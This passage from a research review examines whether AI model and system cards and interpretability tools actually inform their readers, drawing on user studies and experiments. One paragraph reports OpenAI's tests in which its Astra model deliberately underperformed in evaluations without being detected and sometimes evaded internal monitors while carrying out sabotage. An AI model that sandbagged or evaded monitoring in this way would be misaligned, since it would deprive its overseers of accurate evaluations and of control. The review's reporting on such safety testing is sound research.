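| What counts as solving a task | The attempt succeeds | At least one attempt succeeds |
| Tasks solved | 350 | 378 |
| Published score | 70% | 84% |

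Model B scores 14 points higher, but its success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 21% to 84%. It may have succeeded in only one of four attempts at each of the 378 tasks it solved, or in all four. Both extremes are unlikely, but model A's 70% is well within the range.

Suppose company B also publishes a single-attempt score of 74%, or 333 of the 450 tasks. Model B's score on the full benchmark would be about 67% if it failed all 50 missing tasks and about 77% if it solved them all, so the reader still cannot say which model is better.

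The companies could fix this by publishing their results task by task, so that readers could compare single attempts on the 450 tasks that both models tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes bringing scattered results together and flagging scores that are not comparable. Until companies do something like this, a buyer should treat a gap between two cards as a reason to test both models on its own work. Two models in the same company's card are easier to compare, provided the company used the same settings for both.

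Even with identical settings, a test that has become too easy is little help in comparing models. Astra scored 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar games compared with people, so later models have almost no room to score higher. Companies can switch to harder tests, but then readers can no longer compare new models with older ones.

### The case for long reports and company-specific tests

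If companies reported only the tests they all share, their cards would be shorter and easier to compare but would omit risks that have no agreed measure. Campsie and colleagues accept that companies often invent a test because existing ones miss something important.

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, for example, describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Another company could not easily repeat the second test, because the result depends on OpenAI's monitors as well as on the model, but a regulator or a large customer would still want to know about it. OpenAI also reports that it now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools on behalf of outside customers, and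 that these checks use significant computing power.

Some model cards are long partly because they avoid the faults of the Hugging Face cards. A developer can warn in one line that a model "may generate harmful content", but needs several pages to explain how it tested for harm, what the model did and which conditions made its behavior worse. Specialists need those pages to judge whether the test was good. They can also alert other people to what they find, as they did with the Fable 5 card.

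But a long card can leave out basic facts. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture or training data of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, despite the card's 319 pages. Six of the companies in the Transparency Index, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing such basic information. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with details of a model's design and training data, could help competitors work out Google's methods and help attackers find weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for some technical details, but it does not explain why so few companies publish the results of their risk tests.

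Some of the length is repetition. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a specialist's review that calls the document "giant", passes quickly over parts little changed from the cards for three other recent Claude models. Repeated tests let people who follow Anthropic closely see whether the new model does better or worse, but a newcomer may spend the two hours on the routine parts.

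## Whether people read model cards and choose differently because of them

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would help organisations choose a model. Cards can do this only if people open them, understand them and choose differently as a result. Each step needs its own evidence. A website's logs can record that a person opened a card, but not what they understood from it. To find out whether the card changed their choice, a researcher has to know what they would have chosen without it. Most of the evidence concerns short cards for small models.

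### What 20 analysts made of a model card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether people with no formal training in machine learning could follow a standard model card. The Hugging Face card described a small language model for sentiment analysis, which labels sentences as positive or negative in tone. A company might use such a model to sort customer reviews.

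The researchers first interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an untrained analyst would understand the card or know how to act on it, and all ten thought it had too much text to skim. Several objected to its description of the training data as "fairly neutral", and one could not make sense of the phrase. Even one of the experts misread a result at first, concluding that the model worked well for a particular group of people, but changed their mind after noticing how few examples the result was based on.

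For the main study, the researchers advertised for people who used machine-learning models at work. They excluded anyone with a degree-level background in machine learning, statistics or computer science, and chose 20 of the rest. Ten rarely or never coded, and ten coded weekly. In hour-long sessions, the participants explored the card while thinking aloud.

Eight of the 20 could not say correctly what the model did.

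- Four thought it sorted text into categories but did not know which ones.
- Two thought that both this model and the more general one underneath it did sentiment analysis.
- One mistook the dataset for the model.
- One had no answer.

Three of the other twelve got it right but were not confident. The analysts who coded every week responded much like those who did not.

This is about the simplest thing a reader can learn from a model card, and someone who gets it wrong can hardly interpret the error rates. The developers had adapted the model from another one, so the analysts had to combine information from two cards, which caused some of the confusion.

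The analysts mostly looked for a plain statement of what the model was and what it was for. One said they would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds. At 240 words a minute, they would read at most 160 words in that time, fewer than the average Hugging Face card had in 2022. Another wanted to know where the training sentences had come from and who had written them, and distrusted any card with a single performance figure because the developer might have picked the one that looked best.

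### What an interactive card changed

Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts an interactive card they built for the same model. It began with a short summary in plainer language and hid the technical details until the reader asked for them. Charts showed how well the model performed overall and on sentences mentioning particular groups, with a warning when a group had too few examples. Readers could also type in a sentence, see how the model labelled it and record any disagreement.

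Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the new card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use something like it in their daily work. Sixteen credited the visual and interactive elements, 15 the chance to try their own examples, 13 the layout and six the language. Four felt overloaded by it. The analysts preferred the new card even when they set the interactive parts aside, so a developer could probably help readers a good deal just by rewriting the top of the page.

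The study's design favoured the interactive card, however. Everyone saw the standard card first and then watched a demonstration of the new one, so they had more time with the model and more guidance when they saw the new card. Crisan and colleagues report that the new card helped people understand what the model did, but they give no count to compare with the eight who failed with the standard card. A fairer test would have randomly assigned each analyst to one version and asked everyone the same questions.

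Neither version helped readers much with ethics and safety. The interactive card included ready-made sentences for testing how the model treated different groups, but most people preferred to write their own, and only four thought these features could start a discussion. One analyst asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another thought "bias" was a technical term for a model fitting its training data badly, unrelated to discrimination. Two analysts opposed more detailed guidance because it might give readers a false sense of security.

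Nobody in the study had to choose a model, so its only evidence on choice is what people expected to do. One analyst imagined opening six or seven cards and using them to rule out models. Eighteen people described sharing the interactive card with colleagues or clients, and one thought it would be a "godsend" for getting a new tool approved. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who were paid $125 to look at a card. One expert warned that some people read documentation only when they run into a problem, by which time they have usually chosen the model.

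### What readers want to know

Hugging Face asked eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, which part of a model card they looked at first. Its *User Studies* reports that the section on bias, risks and limitations, which developers leave out of most cards, ranked second. But the rankings closely followed the order in which the survey had listed the sections, so they may reflect that order more than the respondents' reading habits.

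The eight were also less keen on interactive cards. Most were overwhelmed by one from Nazneen Rajani, a co-author of the Crisan study, but found an ordinary Hugging Face card concise and readable. Several suggested offering the interactive version to more advanced readers, although Crisan and colleagues wanted interaction to help beginners. Neither group was large enough to settle the matter, but both agreed that readers need to know what task the model performs.

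Some of the information people wanted was more mundane than error rates. One survey respondent in Hugging Face's *Appendix* complained of cards with no licence information, adding that "customers need that info and generally don't have it". A licence sets out whether a company may legally use the model for its purpose. The licence takes one line to state and can rule a model out immediately, so it is probably one of the parts of a card most likely to change a decision.

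Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, analysed 11,278 Hugging Face discussions in which users asked about models. Most questions concerned technical details of how developers had built a model, or how to fix something that was not working. About 40% had received no reply. Toma and colleagues estimated that developers could have answered 42.5% of the questions in advance by following a standard model-card template.

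People clearly want information that cards could supply. But the study is a poor guide to how many read the cards, because someone who found the answer in a card had no reason to post a question, and someone who never opened the card might ask about something it already covered. The template would have left more than half of the questions unanswered. Toma and colleagues recommend adding sections on common usage problems and on the hardware a model needs. These would help people trying to get a model running, many of whom have presumably already decided to use it.

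### The experiment with 42 new cards

Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards affect people's choices by writing detailed cards for 42 models on Hugging Face and tracking downloads. The models were among the 5,000 most downloaded, and each had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, or about 28 hours in total.

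The team added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the following week. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before its card was added with the average in the three weeks after. Downloads can rise or fall across the whole site, so they also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

| Batch | Change with new cards | Change in the comparison group |
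|---|---|---|
| First, 26 models | Up 2.2% | Up 2.4% |
| Second, 16 models | Up 29.0% | No significant change |

The increase in the second batch was hard to attribute to chance, with a margin of error from 10.6% to 47.5%, but the cards in the first batch made no visible difference. The average increase across all 42 models was about 12%, nearly all of it from the 16 models in the second batch.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch because fewer people were downloading models. This is not very convincing, since the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison group went through it too. The small samples, which Liang and colleagues also point out, seem a better explanation for the mixed result. They call for larger randomised studies.

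Even a reliable increase in downloads after a developer adds a model card would not show that anyone had understood the card. Downloads could rise if some people read a warning and went elsewhere while more arrived because the card includes code they can copy. They could also rise if nobody read the warning at all.

| | People who read the warning and leave | New users | Downloads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
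| Warning works | 100 | 390 | 1,290 |
| Warning ignored | 0 | 290 | 1,290 |

Downloads rise by 29% in both cases, but the card has protected people only in the first. A card that warns people effectively could also reduce downloads. Some new users may be responding only to the presence of a card, which makes a model look better maintained. The experiment is reasonable evidence that documentation can sometimes make a model more popular, which gives developers a reason to write cards, but it isn't evidence that cards steer people away from unsuitable models.

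### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that with a laboratory experiment. They used simulated AI systems to create a small version of what economists call a "market for lemons". Buyers in such a market cannot tell good products from bad ones, or "lemons", so they become unwilling to pay for quality they cannot see, and the sellers of good products may leave.

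Researchers recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each. Participants judged whether skin photographs showed cancer, whether a lender should approve a loan and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%.

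Erlei and colleagues made three, six or nine of the ten systems lemons, and varied what participants could find out by pointing at a system on the screen. One group saw only the systems' names. A second group saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. These misleading lemons did well in testing but had poor training data, so they failed on the participants' cases. A buyer has the same problem when a model's published score does not predict how well it will do the buyer's own work. Another 30 people, all in the market with nine lemons, also saw a rating for data quality, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

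The value of the accuracy score depends on how many of the ten systems are lemons. If six are, the four good systems and two of the lemons have high scores, so a system with a high score has a two-in-three chance of being good. Its chance of giving the right answer is ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 15%, or 65%. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own.

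| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% |
| Six | 45% | 65% |
| Nine | 23% | 34% |

If six of the AI systems are lemons, an average person should use one only when they can see the accuracy scores. If nine are lemons, they should rely on themselves whether or not they can see the scores.

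Showing people accuracy scores, however, had no significant effect on how often they handed over a decision. With the score and no-score groups combined, people handed over about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. They were right to hand over fewer decisions as lemons became more common, but they didn't cut back nearly enough, and they learned little about how common lemons were from 30 rounds of feedback.

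People who could see the scores chose lemons less often in all three markets. With three lemons, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than people who saw only names, and with six they got 0.8 more. With nine lemons the gain was 0.3, which could easily be chance. Seeing a single imperfect score was enough to make up for a doubling of lemons from three to six.

Full information helped far more. With nine lemons, people who saw both ratings got about three more answers right out of ten than people who saw only names. They could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions and got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI for reasons that the ratings did not address.

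For oversight, avoiding bad systems matters more than using good ones as often as possible, so the results are fairly favourable to disclosure. But the study's conditions were close to a best case. Participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start. The ratings were true, used the same format for every system and appeared at the moment of choice, whereas someone comparing real models has to find the relevant figures, which the companies may have measured differently. The lemons were also much worse than a coin toss, while the weaker of two real products may be only slightly worse for a given buyer.

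### Model cards in American hospitals

The US government has required something like model cards in health care and then decided to drop them, partly because of who was reading them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its standard for software that supports clinical decisions took effect on 1 January 2025 (ONC, *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet*, 2023). The developer of a certified product had to make 31 facts available to users about any predictive tool in the product, such as an alert for patients at risk of sepsis.

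These "source attributes", as described in Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), covered who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, and its known risks, training data and performance. Developers also had to explain how they would maintain and monitor it. ONC called these the "AI model card" requirements, according to the law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

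In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the model card requirement. Another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency abolished 14 of its 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had planned. ONC kept its plan to remove the model card requirement, which remains in force until 28 December 2026.

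Nonalgorithmic summarises the officials' reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. But according to the post, many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the discrimination rule.

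Clinicians plausibly rarely opened the cards. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert has to decide quickly what to do for one patient, and a description of the tool's average performance is little help with that. But a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the change, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for buying software and keeping it safe.

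The share of clinicians who open a model card may be a poor measure of its effect, because a few readers can choose software for a whole hospital. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a committee of five that approves new software. If only the committee reads the card, about one potential reader in 400 has opened it. But if those five reject a tool because the card shows that it performs badly on patients like theirs, patients across the hospital benefit.

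The commenters' argument also needs evidence, because a committee that can read a card may not read it, or may read it and buy the tool anyway. To settle the question, ONC would have needed to know how often hospitals rejected a tool, or demanded changes to it, because of something in its card. The requirement will have lasted just under two years, which left little time to find out.

Researchers may now get another chance to test whether this information affects what hospitals buy. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts. Some presumably will, while smaller hospitals may lack the bargaining power. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because a hospital that insists on the information is probably more careful in other ways. It would be better to follow both groups from before the requirement ended and see whether the hospitals that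 lost the information began to buy worse tools.

### The missing evidence on system cards

None of these studies measured who reads the system cards of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, what those readers understand, or whether they choose differently. It is not safe to assume that the studies' findings apply to system cards. An average system card is about 50 times as long as the cards that Liang and colleagues wrote, and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring is harder to understand than a test of whether it can recognize a positive review. But system cards also attract expert readers who explain them to others, which a card for a small sentiment model is unlikely to do.

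Expert readers' objections to the Fable 5 card led Anthropic to change a policy, but they don't show how many of the businesses using the model had opened the card or whether any had picked a different model because of it.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether people read the cards and choose differently because of them. They could recruit organisations that are about to choose between two models and give half of them the models' system cards. They could then record which pages people opened, ask them about a weakness that matters for their work, and compare the two groups' choices. The study would have to be fairly large. Even if the cards raised the share of organisations choosing the more suitable model from 40% to 60%, a study of 100 organisations would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

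## Whether interpretability tools help practitioners find errors

Practitioners who build machine-learning models should get more from interpretability tools than almost anyone else, because they know how models tend to go wrong and can often fix faults themselves. If the tools don't help practitioners find errors, they are unlikely to help a hospital manager or a loan applicant find them.

To measure whether a tool helps people find errors, researchers need to plant faults, so that they know what there is to find, and have some participants search without the tool. Few studies do both. Many record only whether participants could use the tool or liked it. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, participants passed one task by displaying a SHAP chart, which shows how much each input contributed to a prediction, and interpreting it aloud. The task did not require them to find anything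 wrong with the model.

### Six problems in a census dataset

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their everyday work, then built six common problems into a task. The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model using charts, and answered questions that pointed them towards each problem. Six used the plots of an additive model, which show each input's effect as a separate curve, and five used SHAP charts.

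The marking was generous, because participants got credit for a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it or asked for more tests.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 of its mistakes | 8 |
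| Missing values | Changed the age of some high earners to 38 | 4 |
| Repeated information | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Duplicate names | Split federal employees among three names for the same job category | 1 |

On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The average of 2.5 also overstates how much the tools helped. A data scientist can doubt a model trained on 1994 data without looking at a chart, and most of the eight who did well on the 20 mistakes did so by recognising that 20 examples were too few. On the other four problems, the group made 11 of 44 possible finds, or one in four.

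### The age-38 error

Real datasets have missing values, and analysts often fill them in with the average. To imitate this, Kaur and colleagues changed the age to 38, the dataset's average, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 people, 250 are high earners. Thirty people are 38, and ten of them (33%) are high earners. The researchers then change the ages of 25 other high earners to 38, so 35 of the 55 people now listed as 38 (64%) are high earners. A model trained on this data learns that 38-year-olds are about twice as likely to have a high income as they really are, and its plot for age has a spike at 38.

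Chang and colleagues found almost the same fault in their intensive-care data, where filled-in values of 332 made patients look healthier. Everyone in the census task had charts that showed the spike, but only four of the eleven questioned it. One who didn't said of the effect, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran extra statistical tests, found that they agreed with the SHAP chart, and concluded "All's good!" But those tests used the same altered data, so they were bound to show the same spike, and their agreement with the chart was no evidence that the data was correct.

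To catch the error, people had to ask why anyone would earn so much more at 38 than at 37 or 39. That takes common sense about careers more than technical skill. In a later survey, a respondent with two months' machine learning experience worried about the spike because the people in it would soon grow older, and the model did not account for this.

Some participants trusted the tools because other people did. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

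### Charts with scrambled labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and types of chart. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had evidently taken in some of what the charts showed. But scrambling made no significant difference to how ready they thought the model was for deployment, how reasonable they found the explanations, or how often they mentioned a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across the survey, about two-thirds of people leaned towards deploying the model.

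The correct charts should not have reassured anyone either, because the data behind them still contained the planted problems. The deployment ratings were similar because one group overlooked nonsensical charts and the other overlooked the faults that accurate charts showed. Many people seem to have decided for other reasons, such as the model's accuracy score and their experience with similar scores.

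Many also misunderstood the charts. When asked what the score on each type of chart meant, fewer than 6% described it accurately for the chart of a single prediction, and about 2% did for each of the other two types. Roughly half got it entirely wrong. People who used additive-model plots read them more accurately than people who used SHAP charts, and found it less tiring. People with longer experience of machine learning also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

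People in the study missed a great deal while using the charts. Because everyone in both parts had a tool, the results don't show whether they would have found more or less without one.

### An experiment with and without tools

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, then divided 119 practitioners into five groups. Everyone worked with the same census data and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and a model.

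One group received a model without built-in explanations. They could write code to make their own charts, and the researchers gave them links and hints. Two groups received ready-made charts, and two received interactive dashboards that let them change inputs, compare cases and filter the data.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Average time | Effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 |
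| Additive-model plots | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 23 | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 |

People without a tool got about three of the five questions right, while people with one got about two. Each question had two acceptable answers among its five options, so a person guessing at random would also get two right on average.

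The tool users were probably not guessing, because the researchers had designed some of the wrong answers to attract people who looked only briefly. For each question, one wrong answer was the obvious conclusion from a glance at the chart, another fitted a common assumption about who earns a high income, and a third was simply wrong.

For example, one question showed a chart of how each input affected the model's score for one person and asked what the model had predicted. The correct answer was an income above $50,000, because the inputs that raised the score outweighed those that lowered it. Participants had to add up the whole chart to see this. Someone would choose "below" if they noticed only the strongly negative starting value, or if they saw that the person had never married and assumed that single people earn less.

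Kaur and colleagues attribute the results to satisficing, which means stopping at an answer that seems good enough. The ready-made charts were so easy to use that people quickly found a plausible answer and moved on. Some said the charts matched what they already believed.

The interactive dashboards did not make people think longer, although the researchers had hoped they would. Dashboard users found the work more tiring than chart users did and asked for more than twice as many hints, yet they finished just as quickly and did no better. One complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Several used the dashboard only to confirm an assumption. Dashboard users seem to have settled for a plausible answer because finding a better one took too much effort, whereas chart users settled because they saw no need to look further.

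### How far to trust the result

Kaur and colleagues report that people with tools were "17% less accurate". The difference is 17 percentage points, from 59% without tools to an average of 42% across the four groups with tools. In relative terms, people with tools gave almost 30% fewer right answers. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a likely range of about 9 to 24 points for the gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

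The difference in time is harder to interpret. In the group without tools, the average was 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 17, so times varied widely, and a few very slow participants may have raised the average a lot. Participants also spent part of that time getting code to work rather than thinking about the model.

People without tools also wrote more of their own code and read more of the documentation, which may be why they did better. If so, the ready-made charts did harm mainly by letting people skip instructive work, and a tool that required users to do some analysis first might avoid the problem. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having no charts from the effect of doing the analysis oneself.

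The questions may also have favoured the group without tools. In the example above, everyone with a tool saw the chart in the question itself, while people without one saw it only if they opened a hint. Wrong answers based on a quick look at the chart were therefore more likely to mislead tool users. People misread real charts too, so including such answers was not unfair, but a test with different wrong answers might well have produced a smaller gap.

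Kaur and colleagues recruited participants through social media, messaging groups and mailing lists. Participants had to rate their machine learning experience at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7, and they received a $25 gift card however well they did. This gave them little reason to spend 20 minutes on a task they could seemingly finish in four by looking at a chart. An engineer responsible for a hospital's model might check more carefully. Kaur and colleagues accept that paying people for correct answers might improve the results, but they think the payments would have to be large.

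The five questions tested whether people understood the data and model, which is not quite the same as finding a fault. The data again contained the age-38 error, but participants only rated how likely the data was to contain errors of that kind. Participants who answered more questions correctly tended to be more suspicious of the data and less confident in their own answers, although both relationships were weak.

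The experiment is good evidence that giving practitioners a chart does not automatically help them understand a model better, but weaker evidence that charts make them understand it less.

### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

The questions in the 2020 study directed people to the right part of the data, but an engineer checking a new model usually has no such help. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a model has a flaw that its user does not suspect.

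Researchers created flawed models by marking some of the training images. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, for example, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. The model learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers added it to X-rays from other age groups, the model's prediction changed to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. In other models, the added signal was stripes or a blurred background.

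Heat maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray had one, but gave no clear sign of trouble when it didn't. This is a serious problem for an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and so has no reason to choose images that include it. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag and the engineer looks at heat maps for 30 X-rays picked at random, there is a better than even chance that none of them will have one.

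The heat maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model ignored it, so an engineer who came across a tagged image might reject a sound model. The maps could not reliably reveal the blurred background.

In a second part of the study, 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds, rating how likely they were to recommend each one from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Some had been warned about the possible flaws and others had not. The table gives the median rating.

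| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Score for named concepts, such as "stripes" | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and also saw the concept scores typically rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who weren't warned.

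That verdict seems slightly harsh. Without a warning or an explanation, people typically gave the sound and flawed models the same rating. With heat maps or concept scores, they rated the flawed model a point lower. They doubted the flawed model rather than rejecting it, but doubt could be enough in a company that investigates any model its reviewers are unsure about. The ratings are noisy, though. Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the typical rating was higher for the flawed model than for the sound one, which is hard to explain except as chance.

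*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply published the same year, suggests that explanations contain clues that people miss. The researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models for each of three types of flaw, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a program to tell from an explanation alone whether it came from a flawed model. On models it had not seen, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even with pictures that did not contain the giveaway mark.

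This is encouraging for anyone who wants software to check explanations for people. But Cardozo and colleagues trained the program on models with the same flaw it later had to detect. It might do much worse with a flaw that nobody had thought to train it on.

### Explanations that leave out the fault

Even a careful reader can miss an error if the explanation doesn't show it. Some tools explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that gives nearly the same answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that the simpler model can match those answers while basing them on quite different factors.

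Researchers built a model that used race and gender, among other things, to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They then produced three sets of simple rules to explain its predictions, each of which matched the model's answer for at least 97% of defendants. Two of the sets did not mention race or gender. This is possible because other facts about a person can stand in for race and gender, so an explanation can name one input while the model uses another.

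The participants were 41 law students who knew something about bail decisions, so the experiment tested subject knowledge rather than skill in machine learning. Each student saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

- 9% of those who saw the model itself trusted it.
- 10% trusted it after seeing rules that included race and gender.
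- 70% trusted it after seeing rules that left out race and gender.
- 88% trusted it when the rules left out race and gender but included previous jail terms and missed court dates.

With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9% and 88% is very large. The students' reasoning was sound, since they had told the researchers beforehand that a bail model should not use race or gender, and they rejected this one when they could see that it did. A data scientist who saw only the misleading rules would have had no better way to discover the problem.

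Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, but a developer could do the same by accident. A tool that looks for the shortest rules that most closely match the model may choose ones that don't mention race.

Irrelevant detail may have a similar effect. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people recruited online saw explanations of a biased model, padded with different amounts of detail that looked informative but was distracting or incomplete. As the title indicates, the padding led to unjustified support for the model.

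### More confidence without more accuracy

In most of these experiments, people gave their opinions of a model. A tool can change those opinions without improving any decision, so it matters that *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy separately. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total, some from a real fraud-detection system and others from public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, and sometimes a SHAP chart, before deciding whether there was a risk. Each chart was one of eight versions, which differed in how the software fills in missing inputs.

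None of the eight versions made the participants more accurate, but the charts consistently made them more confident. The lack of improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, because a SHAP chart looks the same whether the score is right or wrong. To catch a mistake with the chart, an analyst needs information missing from the model's data, such as that a customer with suspicious foreign purchases is on holiday. A more confident analyst may also be less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

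Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that the usual technical measures of a good explanation, including how faithful it is to the model, were poor predictors of whether people found it clear or useful. A developer who chose a chart by its technical score would therefore have little idea how analysts would respond to it.

Trust and behaviour can also change in different directions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who knew the programming language Python, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine changes to a piece of software. An AI system recommended a decision on each change, with varying amounts of explanation.

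| What people saw | Trust, out of 5 | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed notes on specific lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

People trusted the system most when they saw the detailed notes, but followed it most often when they saw only the reasons. The difference in how often they followed it (89% versus 77%) could be chance. But only people who had seen the detailed notes wrote comments disagreeing with the system's reasoning or expressing uncertainty about it. One person overruled the recommendation after noticing that the explanation seemed to contradict it.

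By the study's standard, rejecting the AI's recommendation was always a mistake, because every recommendation matched what the software project had actually decided. The reasons made people's decisions more accurate, but the study cannot show whether they would help anyone catch an error. If people found the reasons just as persuasive when the AI was wrong, they would catch only 11% of its errors, compared with 33% for people who saw no reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest including faulty recommendations in a future study.

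Unlike SHAP charts or heat maps, the explanations were written by the language model that reviewed the code, and its account of its reasons may not match how it reached its decision. A programming error also made some changes appear more often with one type of explanation than another, which could account for part of the difference between the groups.

An interpretability tool that works may well lower users' trust in a model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five types of explanation, including SHAP, on people without expertise in machine learning. The better they understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mostly because they had noticed the bias. A company that judged its tools by how much users trusted the model could therefore discard the ones that helped users notice bias.

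### When tools have helped

Researchers have used interpretability tools to find real faults. Chang and colleagues discovered the problem at 332 by looking at a plot, and Anthropic's researchers traced a model's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training examples. But these researchers knew their tools well and could take as long as they liked. Anthropic's team had also already seen the strange answers, so it knew what it was trying to explain. These cases show that the tools can help experts find faults, but not how many faults those experts missed.

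*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports success in a more controlled setting. Participants had to work out what was wrong with programs that had learned by trial and error how to act in a simulated environment. Some watched a selection of highlights from a program's behaviour. Others could ask to see particular kinds of behaviour, and they did better. They thought of possible faults, requested clips to test their ideas, and changed their minds when the clips did not fit. Those who watched the highlights were less active and more frustrated. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so it does not show that either is better than ordinary testing.

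Lakkaraju and Bastani found a similar result on a very small scale. They let six more law students query the bail model through software that could, for instance, describe how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

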